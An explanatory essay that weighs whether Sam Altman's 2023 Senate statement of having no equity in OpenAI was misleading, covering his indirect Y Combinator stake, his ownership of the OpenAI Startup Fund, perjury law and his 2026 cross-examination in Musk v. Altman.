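# Sam Altman's "no equity" testimony to the Senate and Gary Marcus's challenge to it

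## What Altman told the Senate and what Marcus objected to

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee under oath that he had no equity in OpenAI, meaning no ownership share, and that he did the job because he loved it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has also founded AI companies, was testifying beside him and raised no objection. By the end of that year Marcus was arguing that the answer was only half true, because Altman had an interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he used to run. Marcus later added that Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies under OpenAI's name. Altman was cross-examined about the testimony in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit.

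The hearing was the first in a series that Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, hoped would lead to rules for AI. The third witness was Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Richard Durbin was struck that companies were asking for regulation, and could not recall others coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable AI models. He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, with more room for startups.

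This advice came from an interested party, and Marcus warned that it could lead to regulatory capture, where the rules do little except burden small firms until only the big ones can comply. A senator who cannot judge the technical case for licensing has to decide how far to trust the person making it, and a person with nothing to gain from his company's growth is easier to believe. Marcus had raised the worry about trust in his opening statement, where he said that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us" and that "the sums of money at stake are mindboggling."

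### The exchange with Senator Kennedy

Before the witnesses spoke, Blumenthal had them swear to tell "the truth, the whole truth, nothing but the truth", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) for the website Tech Policy Press. The exchange about money comes at the end of Senator John Kennedy's turn in the official printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Kennedy had asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed the licensing agency, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," to laughter, and offered to recommend other people.

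Then Kennedy asked, "You make a lot of money, do you?" Altman said no, he was paid enough for health insurance, and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy said, "Really?" and Altman said yes. Kennedy found that interesting and told him, "You need a lawyer or an agent." Altman answered, "I'm doing this because I love it."

The two transcripts differ slightly before the line about health insurance, where the official record has "No" and Hendrix has a false start, "I make no…". The sentence about equity is the same in both.

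Kennedy asked Altman about his income. Nobody had asked Altman to list his investments, but he brought up equity himself, which affects how full an answer he owed the senator. Kennedy's joke about needing an agent shows that Kennedy thought Altman had failed to get his share. Altman could have qualified the statement when Kennedy said "Really?" but did not, though the exchange was quick and half in jest. His line about love was a reply to the joke, and it sounds more solemn when quoted alone.

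Senator Cory Booker returned to the subject later in the hearing, calling Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and asking him to explain why OpenAI was a nonprofit. Booker remarked that it had "even capped the VC people", meaning the venture capitalists. Altman said he wanted to build the technology "with humanity's best interests at heart", and Booker said he hoped more of that would get on the record. Neither Booker nor anyone else asked about Altman's own finances.

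### OpenAI's structure and the written testimony

Booker was referring to an arrangement that Altman (2023) had set out in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. OpenAI's main entity was a nonprofit, a public charity, which fully controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The subsidiary could raise money from investors and pay them a return up to a limit, which is why people called OpenAI a capped-profit company. Under a hypothetical cap of ten times, an investor who put in $1 million could collect at most $10 million, and the nonprofit would keep any remaining value. The cap also applied to employees. Altman wrote that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

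The document contains little about who held equity. Altman wrote that a majority of the board was independent and that "Independent directors do not hold equity in OpenAI." He named Microsoft as an important investor that had invested in 2019, 2021 and January 2023. He did not list the other investors or mention any holdings of his own, direct or indirect.

A person has a direct stake in a company if they hold equity in their own name. They have an indirect stake if they own part of a firm or fund that owns part of the company. For example, someone who owns 5% of an investment firm that owns 2% of a company has an indirect stake of 0.1%. That person can truthfully say they own no shares in the company, but they will still be richer if it does well. The cap limits their gain, because the firm cannot pass on profits it was not allowed to collect.

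In a venture fund such as the Startup Fund, limited partners supply the money and share the returns, but they do not choose the investments. The general partner controls the fund, makes the investments and usually takes a share of the profit, called carried interest, which is commonly about 20%. Suppose a fund invests $10 million and sells its holdings for $60 million. At 20%, the general partner takes $10 million of the $50 million profit, and the limited partners get the other $40 million plus their original $10 million.

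Someone can control a fund without putting money into it, and can legally own a fund without receiving its carried interest. The OpenAI Startup Fund invested in other startups, so owning it did not mean holding equity in OpenAI, even indirectly. Any conflict of interest would come from the fund's connection with OpenAI and from what its owner stood to gain.

The committee had some information related to both matters that day. Blumenthal introduced Altman as president of Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. In his written testimony, Altman described the legal software company Harvey and the language-learning company Speak as users of OpenAI's technology, and among his sources he cited the Startup Fund's announcement of its first investments. But a senator would have recognized why these details mattered only by already knowing that Y Combinator held a stake in OpenAI or that Altman owned the fund.

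Altman had one more chance to add to his spoken answer when four senators, including Kennedy, sent written questions after the hearing. Altman (2023) answered them on 22 June in *Questions for the Record*. Kennedy asked about priorities for legislation and how OpenAI tests its models. No senator asked about Altman's finances, and Altman volunteered nothing about them. This is weak evidence of concealment, since witnesses normally answer only what they are asked, but it left his spoken answer uncorrected in the official record.

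### How Marcus's charge grew

Marcus at first spoke well of Altman. Near the end of the hearing, he told the senators that he was sitting next to Altman and that "his sincerity in talking about those fears is very apparent physically". He was referring to Altman's fears about AI, so the remark does not endorse the equity answer, but it does show that Marcus left the hearing with a good impression of him.

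In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, stating that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within days he was on his way back. Fortune (2023) reported Marcus's view that a board so easily overpowered was a bad sign. The same article, published six months after the hearing, repeated as background fact that Altman had no equity, and explained that this lessened his influence with the board.

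Marcus returned to the testimony in December, after Wired reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $51 million worth of chips from Rain, a company in which Altman had a stake. The report reminded him of Kennedy's question. After some digging, Marcus wrote that "I have no equity in OpenAI" was "only half the truth". As far as Marcus knew, Altman held no direct equity. But Altman owned a stake in Y Combinator, which owned a stake in OpenAI, and Marcus guessed that this interest was worth tens of millions of dollars.

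That post contains three claims, which need different kinds of proof. One is the factual claim that the interest existed. OpenAI does not seem to have contested this, but it disagreed with Marcus about the size of the indirect stake, which by his account the company described as a "small investment".

Marcus also claimed that Altman knew Y Combinator had invested in OpenAI. He inferred this from Altman's jobs. Altman had been president of Y Combinator and was chief executive of OpenAI, so he "surely was aware". The inference is reasonable, because it would be odd for someone who had held both positions not to know about the investment. But Marcus did not produce a document or a remark of Altman's to confirm it. Altman may also have known about the holding without having it in mind while trading jokes with a senator.

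The claim that Altman should have disclosed the interest is the only one people can dispute while agreeing on all the facts. In Altman's favor, the question was about what he earned, and his answer was accurate if "equity in OpenAI" means shares in his own name. Marcus has never denied that. But Altman had sworn to tell the whole truth, and he offered the statement as a reason to believe that he was not making money from OpenAI. For that purpose, it makes little difference whether he gains directly or through another firm. Marcus seems to have the stronger argument here, though how much the omission matters depends on how large the stake was. Marcus thought Altman should also have mentioned the chip deal if he was already working on it in May, but Marcus did not know whether he was.

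Much of the December post was about who had been right about the firing. Marcus was arguing with Kara Swisher, a technology journalist who had sided with Altman. He said she saw the board as a disaster that had staged a palace coup over a difference of opinion. That is an opponent's paraphrase, but he quoted her directly in a later post: "A clod of a board stays consistent to its cloddery". Marcus countered with signs that the board had a case. Altman had given up his board seat and agreed to an internal investigation, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who voted to fire him, had stayed on. These signs are weak evidence, since people concede things to end a crisis. Swisher's defense, as far as Marcus reports it, does not address Altman's Senate answer. Altman may have told Kennedy less than he should have even if the board botched the firing.

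In May 2024, Marcus wrote in *What should we learn from OpenAI's mistakes and broken promises?* that Altman "appears to have misled people (including US Senators)". He again granted that the statement about direct equity was correct, but listed what Altman had left out: the Y Combinator holding, ownership of the Startup Fund, and stakes in other companies that might do business with OpenAI. He included the fund in Altman's "personal holdings in OpenAI", which is imprecise because the fund invested in other companies.

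A few days later, Helen Toner, who had sat on the board that fired Altman, alleged in a podcast interview that he had not told the board he owned the fund (Fortune, 2024). Marcus now used harsher wording, writing in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that Altman had "lied by omission" under oath. Calling an omission a lie implies that the speaker meant to deceive, which neither the fund nor the Y Combinator stake shows by itself. Toner's allegation supports Marcus somewhat, because a person might forget a holding in a few seconds of banter, but not telling one's own board about a fund is harder to explain. However, Toner was a party to the dispute, and her allegation was about what Altman told the board, not the Senate.

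Marcus made the most careful version of his objection in September 2024, in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (Marcus, 2024), an excerpt from his book *Taming Silicon Valley*. He conceded that Altman "probably does mostly work for the love of the job", and for the power that goes with it. If so, Altman's line about love was mostly true, and the remaining complaint is that he left out facts and so "passed himself off as more noble than he really is". Marcus was now firmer about what Altman knew, writing that he "had to have known" about the indirect stake, but he still inferred this from Altman's two jobs.

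On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to Congress for the first time since the 2023 hearing. According to Fortune (2025), he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down America's AI efforts. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, called this an about-face and asked whether Altman had meant any of what he said in 2023. "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have," he wrote. Marcus now cited the equity answer as an example of what he saw as Altman's habit of telling people what they want to hear.

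Altman's emphasis had changed by 2025, but he had already raised the risk of slowing American industry at the first hearing. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, the first danger Altman named was that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Marcus said he fully agreed with Altman's answer. A politically alert executive might well stress licensing to one Senate and speed to another. That is a reason to discount Altman's policy advice, but it is weak evidence of what he was thinking when Kennedy asked about money.

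Marcus has since stopped qualifying the accusation. In *Sam Altman's pants are totally on fire* (late 2025), he wrote that Altman's being a liar "is no longer news" and pointed back to his earlier analysis of the Senate testimony. His new evidence, though, was a deposition by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and a dispute over government loan guarantees. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* (April 2026), he took a New Yorker investigation as vindication of his distrust and did not mention the equity answer.

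## The stake held through Y Combinator

Altman's stake through Y Combinator (YC) is the best documented part of Marcus's case, because Altman has confirmed it, most recently on the witness stand in May 2026. People still disagree about how much the stake is worth and whether he should have told the senators about it.

### From Y Combinator to OpenAI

Altman became president of YC in 2014, according to Fortune (2024), and was still running it when he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. In 2016 an offshoot called YC Research gave OpenAI some of its early money. OpenAI was then only a nonprofit and had no shares to offer, so this money cannot have bought equity. Later, a YC investment fund invested in OpenAI's for-profit arm, which made Altman an indirect owner because he has an interest in the fund.

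The fund probably invested in 2018 or early 2019, while Altman was still president of YC, though the exact date isn't clear. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman testified in court that OpenAI's board approved a for-profit subsidiary, and an offering of equity to investors, after Elon Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. Altman left YC in 2019 to run OpenAI, and OpenAI has said that the fund invested before he was full-time. Marcus's inference that Altman "surely was aware" of the holding therefore looks fairly safe.

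Altman took no shares in his own name. In March 2023, Semafor reported that he had not taken a stake when OpenAI added the for-profit entity in 2019. The Sherbrooke Record's *Sam Altman didn't take any equity in OpenAI, report says* (2023) summarized that report. The "no equity" part of the story was therefore public two months before the hearing.

Altman's stake through Y Combinator seems to have become public after the hearing. According to Fortune (2023), he called it "immaterial" on 22 June 2023, five weeks after he testified. He therefore plainly knew about the stake, and was willing to discuss it, when he sent the senators his written answers that same day without mentioning it.

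OpenAI disclosed the stake on its website at about the same time, on a page about its structure dated 28 June 2023. The company wrote that Altman held no equity directly and that his only interest was through a YC fund that had made a "small investment". Altman's written testimony in May had included a similar passage about the board's independence, but without the sentences about his equity and the YC fund. The stake may have become public earlier, since Altman had given the New York Times an interview in March.

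In late 2024 Altman disclosed that he had also held a stake through a fund run by Sequoia, a large venture capital firm, and said that he had sold it. If he still had it on 28 June 2023, OpenAI was wrong to say that the Y Combinator stake was his "only" one. If he had it when he testified on 16 May, his Senate answer left out two indirect stakes instead of one. If he had sold it by then, he had no Sequoia stake to disclose. The date of the sale does not appear to be public, so the Sequoia stake can't be counted against his testimony with any confidence.

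### What the stake could be worth

The only public estimate of YC's stake in OpenAI comes from John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball. In May 2026 he reported that someone who knows several OpenAI investors had put it at about 0.6%. The estimate comes from one unnamed person, whose information is probably second-hand, so every sum that follows could be very inaccurate.

At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 0.6% stake comes to about $5.1 billion. At the $86 billion valuation of December 2023, when Marcus made his guess, it comes to about $0.5 billion. Around the time of the hearing, investors valued OpenAI at roughly $29 billion, which would make YC's holding worth about $170 million.

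Altman owns only part of that, and his share is not public. Here is what he would have under three assumptions about it, ignoring dilution and the profit cap:

| Altman's share of YC's holding | Spring 2023 ($29 billion) | December 2023 ($86 billion) | 2026 ($852 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.7 million | $5.2 million | $51 million |
| 5% | $8.7 million | $26 million | $256 million |
| 10% | $17 million | $52 million | $511 million |

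Marcus guessed "tens of millions" in December 2023, which would require Altman's share of the fund's profits to be between 2% and 19%. If the people who ran the fund took 20% of its profits as carried interest and Altman was due a quarter of that, he would get 5% of the profits, or about $26 million. If he were an ordinary limited partner, he would have needed to supply at least 2.5% of the fund's money. Both are plausible for someone who ran the firm for five years, so Marcus's guess is reasonable. But it is still a guess, and a 1% share would have given Altman only about $5 million.

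The 2023 figures are probably too low because of dilution. When a company issues new shares to raise money, each existing holder's percentage shrinks, and OpenAI raised a lot of money between 2023 and 2026. If YC held 0.6% in 2026, it probably held more in 2023.

The profit cap, however, limited how much YC's stake could be worth. OpenAI announced in 2019 that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. On those terms, YC's holding could have been worth $0.5 billion in 2023 only if the fund had put in a little over $5 million. OpenAI dropped the cap when it completed its conversion in October 2025, so the cap should no longer lower the 2026 figure.

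This arithmetic also largely resolves the disagreement between Marcus and OpenAI over the stake's size. "Small investment" describes what the fund paid, while Marcus was guessing what Altman's share had become worth. An investment of $5 million is small for an AI company, but it could still have made Altman tens of millions of dollars.

The 2026 column is the wrong one for judging what Altman said in 2023, because neither he nor the senators knew that OpenAI would be worth almost 30 times as much three years later. But people hold stakes in startups because of what the companies might become, so a stake worth $5 million on the day of the hearing could still give its owner a reason to care about rules that would help or hurt OpenAI.

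### The cross-examination in Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it roughly $38 million. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's for-profit conversion, and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to undermine a competitor of his AI company, xAI.

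Altman's finances mattered to this case in a way they had not at the hearing, because Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had set out to enrich themselves. Evidence that Altman stood to gain from OpenAI was relevant to that claim. Altman's reliability as a witness also mattered, because the two sides remembered the founders' 2017 talks differently.

Altman testified on 12 May. Questioned by his own side, he said he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and had then given early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. The nonprofit had no shares, so these were presumably interests in other companies. This is decent evidence for his claim that money wasn't his motive, at least at the beginning.

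Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, opened the cross-examination by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. Molo then named four former OpenAI insiders who had testified that Altman misled or deceived them: Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Altman said he did not know what they had said but did not agree with it.

Molo then challenged the truthfulness of Altman's 2023 Senate answer, The Mendocino Voice reported, because Altman had said he had no equity without disclosing his indirect interest. Altman confirmed that he has an indirect interest through YC, and defended his answer by saying that passive ownership through a fund is "well understood". Molo responded by bringing up Senator Kennedy.

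OpenAI had acknowledged Altman's indirect stake in 2023, so the cross-examination revealed less than some of the coverage implied. According to Tech Brew, Molo suggested that Altman had told the Senate he had no equity stake when "it now appears" he did. Nothing reported from the cross-examination indicates that Altman ever held shares in his own name. The new information was his confirmation of the indirect stake under oath and his reason for thinking the omission harmless.

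OpenAI's lawyers soon filed a brief objecting to Molo's questioning, accusing him of rolling out "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". That complaint doesn't apply to the YC stake, because Altman had just admitted it. It may be fair to other parts of the cross-examination, in which Molo went through criticisms from former colleagues and tried to bring up a New Yorker profile of Altman before the judge stopped him.

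OpenAI and Altman won the case because Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was advisory, so its finding did not bind the judge, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The final-day report in The Mendocino Voice's *Musk v. Altman* series called the delay the least interesting of the important issues in the case. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the Senate or Musk, so it is not evidence for or against him on the YC stake.

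### Whether "no equity" was an honest answer

Altman's defenders can argue that his "no equity" statement was true, since the YC fund owns the shares and he owns only an interest in the fund. An investor would not find it odd for a limited partner to say, "I have no equity in that company."

"No equity" could also be read more loosely to mean no ownership by any route. OpenAI later wrote that Altman did not hold equity "directly", which suggests that the company saw the ambiguity. Adding that word would have clarified his Senate answer too. But Altman was speaking off the cuff, and the narrow reading is a normal use of the term, so it seems right to treat his statement as literally true.

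American perjury law strongly protects literally true answers. The leading case is Bronston v. United States (1973). Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt, was answering questions under oath about its finances. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. When the lawyer asked whether he ever had, Bronston replied that the company had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal account in Switzerland for about five years, and his answer implied that he hadn't.

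A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. The Court held that a witness does not commit perjury by giving an answer that is, in Chief Justice Warren Burger's words, "literally true but not responsive" and arguably misleading by implication. The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases*, part of a manual for federal prosecutors, quotes the Court's reasoning that if a witness evades, "it is the lawyer's responsibility to recognize the ...". A jury in such a case should consider whether the witness believed his answer was true, not whether he meant to mislead.

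Like Bronston, Altman made a true statement about one kind of ownership and left his listeners to assume there was no other kind. If "I have no equity in OpenAI" is literally true, a perjury charge based on that sentence would almost certainly fail, even if a prosecutor could show that Altman hoped to mislead Kennedy. But Bronston was dodging a direct question about bank accounts, while nobody had asked Altman about equity. That makes Altman look less evasive, but it also means he chose the topic and can't blame the question for how he answered.

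Marcus's complaint is mostly that Altman told "half the truth" and "lied by omission", which is a different charge from the one answered above. Bronston does not make a misleading answer honest. The law review article *Perjury by Omission* explains that the perjury statute does not cover a witness who deliberately withholds part of the truth, even though the witness swore to tell the whole truth.

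The Court's reasoning also fits a Senate hearing poorly. It relied on a skilled opponent who would notice an evasive answer and press the witness. Kennedy had only a few minutes. His "Really?" was a follow-up of a kind, but to uncover the stake he would have had to ask whether Altman had any interest through a fund, and he had no apparent reason to suspect that YC owned part of OpenAI.

Altman's "well understood" defense has the same weakness. Someone can understand that people own parts of companies through funds without knowing whether Altman has money in one that invested in OpenAI. Kennedy's joke suggests he concluded that Altman would get nothing from OpenAI's growth, which was false. So the answer probably misled him, whether or not Altman meant it to.

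How much that matters depends on the size of the stake. If Altman's share of YC's holding was 1%, it was worth less than $2 million at the time of the hearing, and "immaterial" is a fair description for a man of his wealth. A 10% share would have been worth about $17 million and was likely to grow. Even a 1% share differs from the slivers of hundreds of companies that most people with a pension own, because Altman had been running YC, probably still was when its fund invested, and was now asking Congress to regulate the company it had invested in. Nobody expects pension holders to list their holdings when a senator asks about their pay.

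Altman could easily have given a complete answer, such as "I have no equity in OpenAI, apart from a small interest through my old firm." Kennedy would probably have made the same joke. Altman had no good reason to leave the stake out, but he also had little to gain by hiding it, so haste or habit explains the omission about as well as deceit does.

Disclosure elsewhere doesn't make up for the omission either, because on the known dates, OpenAI's web page and Altman's "immaterial" remark both came after the hearing. Nor did they correct the general impression that Altman had no equity, which Fortune still reported as background in November 2023. They do count in Altman's favor on intent, because someone trying to hide a stake from the public would probably not let his company publish it six weeks after the hearing.

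### Paul Graham as a character witness

In March 2023, YC co-founder Paul Graham was asked, in effect, why Altman would work on something "that won't make him richer". Graham's answer, which Fortune repeated from the New York Times, was that lots of people do this once they have enough money, and that Altman also likes power. The first part of that answer supports what Altman told Kennedy about loving the job. But the premise that OpenAI would not make Altman richer was wrong if he held an interest in it through YC.

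Graham has been more guarded about Altman's honesty. As the Musk trial began in late April 2026, he wrote that Altman was "not qualitatively different from other powerful people in SV" (Silicon Valley), according to The Ringer (2026). He didn't say how honest those people are. Graham had also disputed that month that YC had forced Altman out as its president. Gruber noticed that in all these remarks Graham never said outright that Altman was honest and trustworthy, which would have carried a lot of weight coming from him.

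Gruber's other objection was that Graham also has a financial stake in OpenAI. Graham and his wife, Jessica Livingston, are two of YC's four founding partners, and Gruber thinks publications that quote Graham on Altman's character should disclose the stake. He doesn't claim it makes Graham's opinion worthless, but he writes that Graham personally has "billions of dollars at stake", which his evidence doesn't establish. If YC's holding is worth $5.1 billion, Graham would need about 40% of it to have $2 billion, and neither his share nor Altman's is public. Even a 2% share would be worth about $100 million, which would be enough to justify disclosure.

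## Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invested in other companies, so Altman's answer to Kennedy was accurate about it even on the loose reading of "equity". The complaint about the fund has to be that Altman could make money from running OpenAI without owning any of it. The fund used OpenAI's name and relied on its help, so he could do so if he was due a share of the fund's profits.

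### A fund under OpenAI's name

When the fund launched in 2021, Altman described it as "a $100m fund managed by OpenAI", according to AI Business' *OpenAI launches $100m fund for startups with "big AI ideas"*. VentureBeat reported that he planned to make large early investments in perhaps ten companies at most, in fields such as health care, climate change and education. Microsoft and other OpenAI partners supplied the money. The startups would also get early access to OpenAI's future systems, support from its team, and credits for Microsoft's cloud service.

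A year later, the fund's web page for founders, OpenAI's *Investing in startups with big ideas about AI*, said that the managers included members of OpenAI's leadership and technical staff. OpenAI had put no money into the fund and did not own it, though most readers of the page would have taken it for a corporate venture fund, in which a company invests its own money in startups and keeps the profits.

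The fund filed a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing. It had raised $175 million from 14 investors since October 2021, according to Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a newsletter post about the fund's filings. The notice named Altman as manager of the general partner. A separate filing, which the SEC requires of investment advisers, showed that he owned and controlled the fund. Nongaap's theory about a front company, which draws on these filings, is speculation, but the filings themselves are public records.

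Journalists still took the fund to be OpenAI's. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Raises $175 Million For Startup Investment Fund* (2023) covered the May notice within hours and reported that OpenAI had said it would put $100 million into the fund. That December, *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) still called it "OpenAI's corporate venture fund" and reported that the university's endowment had invested in it. So Altman had not hidden his role from the regulator, but a senator or a director would have had to look for it.

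In a class action filed against OpenAI in June 2023, which Nongaap quotes, the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that some people had obtained an ownership interest in OpenAI by participating in the fund. If that were true, Altman's answer would be much harder to defend. But the lawyers made the allegation "upon information and belief", meaning that they thought it was true but didn't know it first-hand. They also alleged that the fund had provided OpenAI's for-profit arm with its initial funding, which can't be right, because that arm dates from 2019 and the fund started raising money in 2021. The ownership allegation isn't a good reason to treat the fund as equity in OpenAI.

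### How the ownership came out

The Information says it was the first to report that Altman was the fund's main owner. The story spread on 15 February 2024 with Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024), which pointed out that neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit owned the fund. Axios focused more on who controlled the fund than on whether Altman was getting rich. OpenAI's board had fired him three months earlier, and Axios asked whether any contract would have prevented him from keeping the $175 million fund, which carried OpenAI's name, if he had stayed fired. OpenAI did not answer.

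The New York Times reported, in a passage Nongaap quotes, that some directors also feared Altman was using the fund "to skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure". The nonprofit's board could overrule Altman on what OpenAI did, but it had no obvious power over a fund he owned.

Altman gave up the fund soon afterwards. Hu (2024), in *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*, reported for Reuters that an SEC filing dated 29 March 2024 showed that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021. Hu also wrote that Altman had raised the money from the outside investors and made the investment decisions, so his role was more than nominal. OpenAI credited Hathaway with leading several of the investments, including the legal software company Harvey and the coding tool Cursor.

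OpenAI has reportedly set up its second fund in the ordinary corporate way that people had assumed it used for the first. Everything Startups' directory entry, *OpenAI Startup Fund*, lists OpenAI as the only investor and puts the second fund at $400 million as of August 2026.

### OpenAI's explanations

OpenAI first explained the arrangement in February 2024, when a spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to start quickly and that "due to our structure" the easiest way was to put the fund in Altman's name. "We have always intended for this to be temporary," the spokesperson said. The company added that it might need to re-examine its governance before changing the fund, and that its priority was to establish a new board.

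The "temporary" arrangement lasted about two and a half years, a long time for a stopgap. There is some evidence that Altman didn't mean to run the fund indefinitely. According to The Information, OpenAI's representatives were telling venture capitalists in 2023 that they wanted an established investor to lead it. But Altman could have kept ownership even if someone else led the fund, and he gave it up only after it had drawn press attention.

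At the time of the transfer, OpenAI gave a second explanation. Quartz reported the company's statement that the original arrangement had "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". This claim matters more than the first explanation because it is about whether Altman could profit from the fund, not why he owned it. If it is true, he had little to disclose to Kennedy, who had asked him about money.

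Altman gave a third explanation on 12 May 2026, when his own side questioned him at the Musk trial. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Field, 2026), reports his testimony that he had never received any money from the fund. He said he had held the general partner position temporarily because he was "the only person on the executive team without OpenAI equity", and that there would have been "adverse tax consequences" if any of the others had taken it.

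These explanations are compatible, since a tax problem for everyone else could be what made Altman the easiest choice "due to our structure". But OpenAI does not seem to have mentioned tax in 2024, when it was the obvious thing to mention, and it isn't clear which tax rule Altman had in mind. If Hathaway could take over in 2024 without a tax problem, it is also unclear why he didn't do so in 2021, when he was already a partner. He may have held no OpenAI equity, or OpenAI may have wanted one of its executives in charge at the start. Any advice OpenAI's tax lawyers gave in 2021 would show whether tax was the reason at the time.

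Altman's testimony that he never received any money from the fund also leaves open whether he had a right to future profits. Venture funds typically pay out profits only when their companies go public or get bought, which often takes seven years or more. An ordinary general partner of a fund that started in late 2021 might well have received no profits by 2024 and still have been owed a large sum. The testimony does rule out management fees, the annual payments of around 2% that most funds make to their managers from the first year. On $175 million, those would have been about $3.5 million a year. The only evidence that he had no right to future profits is OpenAI's statement that he had no financial interest.

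### What a general partner would normally earn

Critics found that statement hard to believe because owning a venture fund usually pays so well. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*, the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets by the time of the transfer. Its investors had committed $175 million.

Suppose the fund sold everything for $325 million, a profit of $150 million. At 20%, the general partner's carried interest would be $30 million, and the investors would keep the other $120 million on top of their original $175 million. The same sum for a worse and a better outcome looks like this:

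| Fund sells its holdings for | Profit over $175 million | General partner's 20% | Investors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $25 million | $5 million | $195 million |
| $325 million | $150 million | $30 million | $295 million |
| $525 million | $350 million | $70 million | $455 million |

The $325 million was a value on paper, before any debts, and the fund may never have sold at that price. Altman would probably not have kept all of the 20%, since partners who find and manage the investments expect a share. Half of that 20% would still have been $15 million, about what a 10% share of YC's holding in OpenAI was worth at the time of the hearing.

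None of this shows that Altman was due anything, since he may have signed away the profits or held the position on behalf of someone else. The SEC filings can't settle the question because they show who owns and controls a fund, not how the partners divide the profits. Two private contracts would settle it. The fund's partnership agreement with its investors sets the rate of carried interest, if there was any, and the operating agreement of the general partner, OpenAI Startup Fund GP I, LLC, sets out who receives that money. If Altman waived his share, there should be a clause or a separate waiver. A waiver from 2021 would fully support OpenAI's statement, while one from early 2024 would mean that he had an interest when he spoke to Kennedy. The annual tax forms on which partnerships report each partner's share of income would be a useful check.

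OpenAI could probably settle the dispute by publishing a page or two of these agreements. It does not appear to have done so, or to have said who was entitled to the general partner's share if Altman wasn't. Companies rarely publish such contracts, so its silence isn't strong evidence that the statement is false, but the only public support for the statement is the word of OpenAI and Altman.

### Whether the fund belongs in Marcus's charge

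Marcus added the fund to his list of what Altman had left out of his Senate answer. It fits there less well than the YC stake, which Altman has confirmed was an interest in OpenAI, because people dispute whether the fund gave him any interest at all.

If Altman was due carried interest, a share of the fund's profits, the omission would be serious, and arguably worse than leaving out the YC stake. Altman had told Kennedy that he was paid enough for health insurance, but carried interest would have been a possibly large reward for his work as OpenAI's chief executive. It would also have given him a financial interest in his own policy advice, because he was urging the senators to regulate startups more lightly and the fund owned parts of several.

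If Altman was due no money from the fund, he had no need to tell Kennedy about it. Owning the fund gave him power, but nobody had asked him about that. On the public evidence, it seems wrong to count the fund as a second hidden stake. His ownership is better evidence on whether he was open with OpenAI's board, which needed to know who controlled the fund whether or not he profited from it.

### How the board learned of it

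According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), a blog about AI litigation, Helen Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman kept presenting himself as an independent director with "no financial interest in the company" while the board did not know he owned the fund. The directors almost certainly knew the fund existed, since OpenAI had announced it publicly.

The remark about independence matters because Altman's written testimony to the Senate had tied being independent to holding no equity. A director who owned a fund in OpenAI's name would be harder to call independent, even if he had no right to the fund's profits.

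Sworn testimony from Musk's lawsuit describes how the directors learned about Altman's ownership. Entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering asked Adam D'Angelo, who was on the board with Toner, about possible conflicts of interest around the fund. He then asked the other directors how it worked. The witness said that in the exchange that followed, "we learned that Sam was the owner of the fund." The quotation comes from Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it*, an online article that doesn't name the witness and is not a strong source.

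The witness was evidently a director other than D'Angelo. It could have been Toner, Tasha McCauley or Ilya Sutskever, who all sat on the board in 2023 and testified in the case. If it was Toner, the deposition repeats her podcast story under oath, which makes it more credible but does not add a second person's memory. If it was McCauley or Sutskever, two directors remember it independently.

A book on OpenAI by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, which draws on insiders, provides some support. According to a summary of an excerpt, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the fund. However, Hagey's insiders may include the same former directors, so the book may not be a separate source.

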